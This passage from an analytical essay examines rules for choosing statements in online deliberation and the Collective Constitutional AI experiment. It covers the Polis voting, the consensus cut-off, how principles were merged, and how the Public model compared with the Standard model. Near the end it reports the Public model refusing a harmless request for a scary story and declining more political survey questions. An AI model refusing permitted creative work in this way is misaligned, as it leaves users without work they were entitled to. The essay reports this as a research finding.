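The procedure also produced some of the gains. On a question about how administrators had handled the protests, the slate with the best max-min agreement satisfied JR but left 23% of participants unrepresented. The procedure reduced this to 2%, at a price of 1.02. A convener who checked only for JR would have missed this improvement.

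Surprisingly, a classifier that ignores votes represented more people than max-min agreement did. Revel and colleagues suggest that qualities such as respect may appeal to a wider range of people than the three political groups capture. A less flattering explanation they mention is that Remesh may predict more approval for longer comments, which the classifier also scores higher.

### Seven rules on the same votes

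Hafid and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations on six of these ten questions, so their study is not a replication. They compared seven selection rules and sorted the questions by how well five randomly chosen statements represented participants. On four "consensual" questions, the random statements left less than 5% of participants unrepresented, so almost any rule would work well. On two "controversial" questions, they left more than 20% unrepresented. One asked what makes a protest appropriate (307 participants), and the other asked how personal experience had influenced people's views of the right to assemble (105 participants).

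The study measured the share of unrepresented participants, overall and in the median political group, and how much support the slate's most widely acceptable statement had across political groups. It also measured diversity in two ways. The coverage gap is the distance between the most neglected statement and the nearest one on the slate, where distance is the share of participants who vote differently on the two. Redundancy is the share of the slate that repeats other statements on it, judged by votes, not wording.

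| Rule | How it chooses | Results on the controversial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random, averaged over 100 draws | Baseline |
| Engagement | Most approvals | Represents people about as well as random choice, or worse |
| Bridging | Highest max-min agreement across political groups | Most cross-group agreement; usually leaves more people out than the JR rules |
| Diversity | Smallest coverage gap | Least redundancy; can represent more people than JR on medium-length slates |
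| JR | Reaches the most unrepresented people, then fills up at random | Large early gains in representation |
| Balanced JR | Also gives each statement an equal share of participants | Large early gains in representation |
| DiverseBJR | Balanced JR with a preference for dissimilar statements | Usually leaves the fewest people out with two or three statements |

Engagement does badly because popular statements often have the same supporters, so adding another one adds few new supporters. Statements chosen by the JR rules had about as much cross-group agreement as those chosen by Engagement, but less than those chosen by Bridging. Bridging is therefore the better choice for a convener who needs one proposal that left and right can both accept, while DiverseBJR looks better for a very short overview of what people think.

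In Revel and colleagues' results for the same two questions with eight statements, ranking by approvals left 25% unrepresented on appropriate protest and max-min agreement left 28%, compared with 8 or 9% after imposing JR. On personal experience, the shares were 16%, 8%, and 1 or 2%, respectively. Hafid and colleagues say that Bridging consistently improves on Engagement, but it did not always do so on these longer slates.

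DiverseBJR is the paper's own rule. Like the paper's version of balanced JR, it repeatedly picks the statement with the most unmatched supporters and matches up to n/s of them to it, starting with people who have the fewest other statements they could be matched to. DiverseBJR also breaks ties in favour of statements with few similar ones. When no statement has enough unmatched supporters left, it tries to fill the place with a statement unlike those already on the slate. There is no proof that a slate with all the desired properties always exists, so the program approximates one.

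The test for similarity is very loose. In the main experiments, two statements count as similar unless more than 80% of participants vote differently on them. Any two statements with 70% approval each therefore count as similar, regardless of their content, because at most 60% of participants can vote differently on them. Hafid and colleagues found that the rule worked better with high thresholds than with low ones. But at 80%, the rule can hardly be working by removing duplicates in the ordinary sense, and the reason for its advantage remains unclear.

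They also asked ChatGPT to choose statements, but left it out of the main comparison because it sometimes returned fewer than they had requested.

### Political groups and predicted votes

Neither analysis tested Polis's clusters. The political groups were based on participants' self-reported leanings rather than their votes. K-means would form groups from the votes on protests, and these might not match the political groups, so bridging could leave out more or fewer people. Bridging also corresponds only to Polis's list of common ground, while a full Polis report includes statements typical of each group. The Remesh data are public, so an analyst could add k-means groups to the comparison without running a new consultation.

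Another weakness is that participants voted on only a few statements each, and both studies relied on Remesh's predictions for the rest. They counted a predicted probability of agreement above 50% as approval and anything lower as disapproval. Someone with a 45% chance of agreeing with each of eight statements would therefore count as unrepresented, although they would have a 99% chance of agreeing with at least one if the chances were independent. At 55%, they would count as approving all eight.

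Each study also used the same predictions to choose the slates and to evaluate them. If the model wrongly predicts that thirty people support a statement, a JR rule may choose it for that reason, and the evaluation will count those thirty people as represented. This probably inflates the scores of the JR rules and DiverseBJR the most, because they favor statements supported by people not yet represented. A fairer test would hide some of the real votes, choose the slate without them, and use them to evaluate it.

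Hafid and colleagues repeated their analysis on complete votes from a British study, in which people in groups of five each wrote an opinion and rated the others'. The JR rules again did well, but each of the 174 vote tables had only five participants and five statements, and the researchers acknowledge that a list of five doesn't need an algorithm to shorten it. They left out Bridging because the public data did not include political leanings.

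The researchers call it unexpected that Engagement represented the most people in this check when there was only one place to fill. That result was inevitable, because the statement with the most approvals always leaves the fewest people without a statement they approve. Under JR, a group can claim a single place only if it includes all five participants. If no statement has unanimous support, their implementation of JR picks one at random.

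Whoever runs a live platform also has to decide who counts as a participant. Revel and colleagues leave this open for social media, where it could mean every user or only those who saw a post. Suppose 1,000 people vote on Polis but only 400 stay for more than a few statements. To claim one of the eight places in a slate, a group would need 125 people if everyone counts, but only 50 if the count is limited to those who stayed. Both teams warn that results from old votes may not hold once a platform uses the rule, and Revel and colleagues recommend testing it on randomly chosen live users.

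### What a decisive experiment would need

All three studies are about which statements a summary should contain. They don't establish whether the clusters match real camps, and ratings of a summary can't show this. A cluster summary may get poor ratings even when the camps are real, because the statements that best distinguish two camps may not be the ones their members care about most. It may also get good ratings when the groups are arbitrary, if the statements happen to be popular.

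To test the summaries, researchers could ask everyone in a conversation to vote on every statement, then randomly assign people to see slates of the same length and layout. The rules for choosing the slates should include Polis's, a JR rule, popularity and random choice. Another slate should use Polis's formulas with fake groups, the same sizes as the real ones but with randomly chosen members. If it did as well as the slate from the real groups, the clustering would add nothing to the choice of statements. The experiment would need to cover many topics, because on a single topic one unusually good or bad statement could decide the outcome.

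It would also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the ratings, researchers need about 390 people per rule. Detecting the same difference within a minority that makes up a tenth of participants takes about 3,900 per rule. This is a lot but not unrealistic. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a study of summaries written by language models, collected opinions on ten questions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 people judge the summaries. It also found that language models' judgments agreed only weakly with people's, so simulated raters would be a poor way to save money.

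Testing for camps requires a different design. Researchers could ask a random sample of the population to vote on two sets of statements about the same topic, several weeks apart, with a different convener writing each set. If the camps are real, most people who share a cluster the first time should share one the second time. An evenly spread crowd would partly pass this test too, because people near opposite ends would usually stay on opposite sides of the dividing line. So the researchers would also have to check whether someone's cluster helps predict their new votes once their position on a continuous scale is known.

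## Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, used Polis to ask about a thousand Americans how a chatbot should behave. The two organisations ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, rewrote the top ones as principles and trained a language model on them. The main account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), gives enough detail to estimate how much the result depended on the opinion groups.

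### How a constitution enters training

A constitution in this sense is a list of principles that a language model uses to choose between two responses, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two responses to each prompt in a database better fits a principle. A preference model learns from many such choices to score new responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring responses.

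Training a model on people's choices between responses is more common than training it on a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls a constitution more transparent, because the public can read and debate a list of principles more easily than a large set of crowdworkers' choices.

Claude's constitution at the time had 58 principles. Anthropic employees had compiled it, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang and colleagues call it the Standard constitution and compare it with the Public constitution, which was developed using Polis.

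### The participants and their statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which its tools did not cover. Huang and colleagues accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because unscreened participants in the pilots often submitted confused or off-topic statements. They assumed that this screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the screening required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample represents adults who were already following generative AI.

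The researchers started with 21 seed statements. Seven came from Anthropic's constitution, and the researchers marked eight as potentially controversial, including one that the AI should protect free speech even when confronted with offensive content. They also changed Polis to require participants to cast 30 votes before writing a statement, and told them in the instructions that they could finish after 40 votes.

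CIP moderated the conversation alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed about three quarters of the 1,127 submitted statements, leaving 275, while the conveners in Gelauff's collection rejected fewer than half. CIP took out duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. It also removed a statement that people with criminal records should have restricted access to AI. In its October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic cites this as an example of a subjective decision and accepts that reasonable people may disagree with it.

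Participants cast 38,252 votes. Even if all of these were on the 275 remaining statements, they filled only 13.9% of the vote matrix's 275,550 cells. At least 86% of the matrix was therefore empty, about the same as in the Uber conversation. These totals give an average of 38 votes per person, not the published 34. The published figure may be votes per statement, since dividing the votes by the 1,127 submitted statements gives 34, or it may include participants whom the researchers later removed.

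Participants had a target of 40 votes, so the missing votes were probably spread more evenly across them than usual. This reduces the risk that Polis separated active participants from inactive ones, but it does not make the positions on the map precise. Two people who each voted on 38 randomly chosen statements would have voted on only about five of the same ones.

### The two opinion groups

Polis found two groups, with 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B. These add up to more than 1,002 because the published chart includes participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid.

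Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed for lack of consensus across the groups. One was that the AI should prioritise the common good over individual preferences or rights. The other was that it should prioritise personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the seeds had made a material difference, because there were so many other statements and only the first voters were more likely to see the seeds. This argument is more convincing for the list of principles than for the groups. The controversial seeds probably had large PCA weights because of Polis's routing and their early start. If so, the researchers' choice of controversies helped determine who was in Group A or Group B. Recomputing the groups without the seeds would test this.

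Most statements were much less divisive. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as

1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The median was 0.25, which corresponds to 87.5% agreeing and 12.5% disagreeing if nobody passes. "Collective Constitutional AI" concludes that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides". The data do not test this, because the researchers did not break down the votes by demographic characteristics, and the opinion groups need not match political parties. The researchers also did not check whether the groups were distinct camps.

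### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The highest group-aware consensus score was 0.96, the median 0.70 and the lowest 0.04. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and found 95. They then went down the list of statements, ranked by score, until they had 95 ideas from the public, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They wanted a constitution of similar length and density because they knew their training method worked with one like that, so the cut-off does not reflect a judgment about how much agreement a principle needs.

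Three people then merged similar statements. For example, "AI should be law-abiding" and "The AI should never override the law" became one principle. The paper lists about 71 statements that were merged into 34 principles. If the other 41 principles came from one statement each, about 112 of the 275 statements passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Submitted statements | 1,127 |
| Statements after moderation | 275 |
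| Statements above the cut-off (estimate) | about 112 |
| Distinct ideas in them | 95 |
| Principles in the Public constitution | 75 |

Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Participants never voted on the merged or reworded versions.

Merging similar statements also affects training, because an idea that appears in several principles counts more often. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Anthropic was unsure about removing repetitions from the public's version. Keeping them might have represented majority opinion better, but some people had probably repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier statement.

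Huang and colleagues estimate that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. A small part of the overlap came from the researchers' seed statements. Nine of the 21 are recognisable in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), and five of those nine were based on the company's principles.

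None of the eight seeds marked as controversial is among the nine, although one principle covers conspiracy theories. Some of the statements that passed are too general to give much guidance, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable".

### The two models

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and random seeds. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, which was small even in 2023. Later models have surpassed them, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

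| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The differences in the first three rows are too small to matter. The Elo ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons per pair of models. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this lead barely significant, while Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference in either rating.

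The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test that asks questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the overall difference as "clear but small". The emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. The Public model may also have been more willing to withhold judgment, which would help on questions that have no supported answer.

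The Public model did refuse more often on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. Its answers matched those of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the Standard model's did. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker match to the principles on impartiality, which probably made the model decline more political questions.

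The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the Public and Standard models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model responded that it had no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one, but the Public model refused, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Participants who agreed that an AI should not be scary may not have meant that it should refuse to write horror stories.

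Some supporters overstated these results. A speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government site, said the constitution written by Anthropic's top researchers "pales in comparison" with the public's. CIP called the experiment a success but was more excited about the process than the model.

### How much depended on the clustering

The evaluations cannot show whether the opinion groups mattered, because the researchers did not train a third model on the statements with the most support overall. No published re-analysis seems to have tried a different number of groups. But the cut-off and the group sizes allow some inferences.

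With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each group, because neither factor can exceed 1. If the groups voted on each statement in proportion to their sizes, every statement that passed had at least 82% support overall, and every statement above about 90% passed. The division into groups could then decide the outcome only for statements with between 82% and about 90% support.

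Many statements may have been in that range, since a statement with 84% support in both groups would score 0.71, close to the median. Whether the groups changed the outcome depends on how much they disagreed. A statement with 88% support overall would fail only if support was about 17 percentage points lower in Group B than in Group A, while at 86% a gap of about six points would be enough.

**Another number of groups.** With three groups, the scores would have been lower, but so would the cut-off, because the researchers wanted 95 ideas. Only a change in the order of the statements would have changed the constitution. Suppose Polis had split Group A into two groups that each supported the following two invented statements as strongly as Group A did:

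| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Score with two groups | Score with Group A split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 75% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Second statement | 82% | 89% | 84% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

With two groups, only the second statement passes. After the split, the first statement ranks higher and might replace the second. Changes like this could have altered some of the 75 principles, but only by replacing one widely popular statement with another. A different number of groups (K) would be unlikely to bring in a statement that sharply divided the participants.

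Lowering the cut-off from 0.723 to 0.70 would have admitted about 25 more statements, since about 112 scored above 0.723 and half of all statements scored above 0.70. On average, a statement had at most 139 votes, about 90 from Group A and 49 from Group B. With that many votes and 85% support in both groups, a statement would score 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.05. Chance could therefore have decided whether many of the statements near the cut-off passed. Under Polis's usual formula, a statement submitted late could pass with only five agree votes in each group and no other votes, which give a score of 0.73.

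Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true reference point for the cut-off. They could have matched the 58 principles of the Standard constitution instead of its 95 ideas, which would have made the public's version about a quarter shorter. They could also have kept all the statements and used the scores as weights in training.

Requiring justified representation (JR) would probably not have changed the selection of principles. If we treat the 75 principles as a slate, a group of 14 like-minded people among the 1,002 participants is large enough to claim a place. But every principle had at least 82% support, so it is very unlikely that all 14 members of such a group agreed with none of them. Lindeboom and colleagues removed statements with majority approval from their own Polis data, partly because in some conversations those statements made it trivial to cover most participants.

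Even a sizeable minority would have little claim under the stronger axiom, EJR. For example, 200 participants who agreed with an omitted statement could not reach the threshold in the test described earlier if each of them approved at least 14 of the 75 principles. They could care far more about the omitted statement than about any of those principles, but agree votes do not measure how much people care.

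Anthropic's team debated until the launch whether to use All Our Ideas instead of Polis, and built a prototype with it. All Our Ideas would not have produced opinion groups. It might have changed the ranking of principles more than a different K would have, because participants would have had to say which of two popular principles they preferred.

Moderation and rewording probably also influenced the constitution more than K did. They determined which ideas people could vote on and what the model read in training, whereas K could affect only the order of the statements that remained after moderation.

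### Criticisms and replies

A statement that most of Group B rejected could not pass even if everyone in Group A supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is therefore not quite accurate in describing the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern. But the score protects a minority only if the clustering identifies it as a group. If 14% of each group opposed a statement, it would score 0.74 and pass. The same 140 people could oppose every principle in the constitution without affecting the outcome.

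Another criticism is that Anthropic and CIP ran a single round of voting and did not ask participants to approve the finished text. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that the public should ratify the principles and have regular opportunities to revise them, and that AI courts should develop case law from them. Anthropic and CIP had told participants that their votes would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab, which is a weaker promise than letting them write the rules.

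A survey could at least have tested whether participants accepted the wording. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which compares two algorithms for writing constitutions, shows how this might work. It showed 51 people both constitutions and asked which they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI behaviour for the US population. Another 50 people judged individual principles. Asking Polis participants the same questions would show whether they still supported the statements after merging and rewording.

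Huang and colleagues note that participants saw no examples of how a principle would change the chatbot's behaviour and could not discuss the statements with each other. They add that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that the constitution has no rule for conflicts between principles. One principle is to give responses that "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter", while others are to avoid harmful or unlawful content. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts and say that real use would need much more human input.

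The researchers defend their procedure mainly by pointing to its openness. They released the data and code, had several people merge the statements independently, and changed the wording as little as they could. They also say they want to avoid strong claims that the input represents the will of the US public. Openness makes the process easier to check but does not make the individual decisions less subjective.

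It is also unclear how closely the Public model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Anthropic also says that using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A principle on accessibility, for example, can have little effect if the two responses being compared are equally accessible. The small differences between the models may therefore understate how much of a difference the public's principles could have made.

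### What followed

Other developers consulted the public too, though often without clustering votes. Meta held a Community Forum with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), where people from several countries deliberated about AI chatbots. The forum's report compares people who had used AI with those who had not. Non-users were much less willing to accept offensive chatbots, but the gaps generally narrowed after the discussions. Because the groups were defined by experience with AI, the researchers could measure how opinions changed without having to establish that the groups were real.

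OpenAI funded experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists the difficulties they encountered, including frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and combining views on polarising issues. It concludes that developers have clearly explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully. This general assessment does not rule out that individual principles from such consultations influenced later models.

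Researchers are also testing whether AI agents can argue on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compared such agents with other processes, including direct discussion of a policy, in a study completed by 814 Americans. The recruitment quotas covered race and political affiliation, unlike those for the Polis experiment. Participants changed their policy preferences after each process, but more after direct discussion than after agents had represented them. They also preferred agents that argued more assertively. Each agent represents one person, so the method avoids assigning people to opinion groups, but it relies on the agent to represent that person correctly.

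CIP's *Community Models* describes the most direct successor. CIP let communities write constitutions with Polis and again used group-aware consensus to select the principles. For each question, the AI consults the constitution, drafts a response, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. CIP did not retrain a model for this process.

CIP describes three of these communities: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The third group wanted the AI to recommend getting legal advice before having contact with a parole officer, because parole officers may learn what people tell their therapists. CIP doubts that an outside panel of experts would have thought of this request, which is also much more specific than most of the 75 principles from 2023.

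All three communities completed their constitutions, but few members kept using the chatbots. CIP found that people tended to name abstract values before concrete needs, and that individuals could often get what they wanted by giving an ordinary chatbot better instructions. It now sees more use for shared constitutions in institutions such as schools, hospitals and courts, where users cannot change the system themselves.

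CIP does not say how many people voted in these communities, so it is hard to judge how much individual votes affected which principles were selected.
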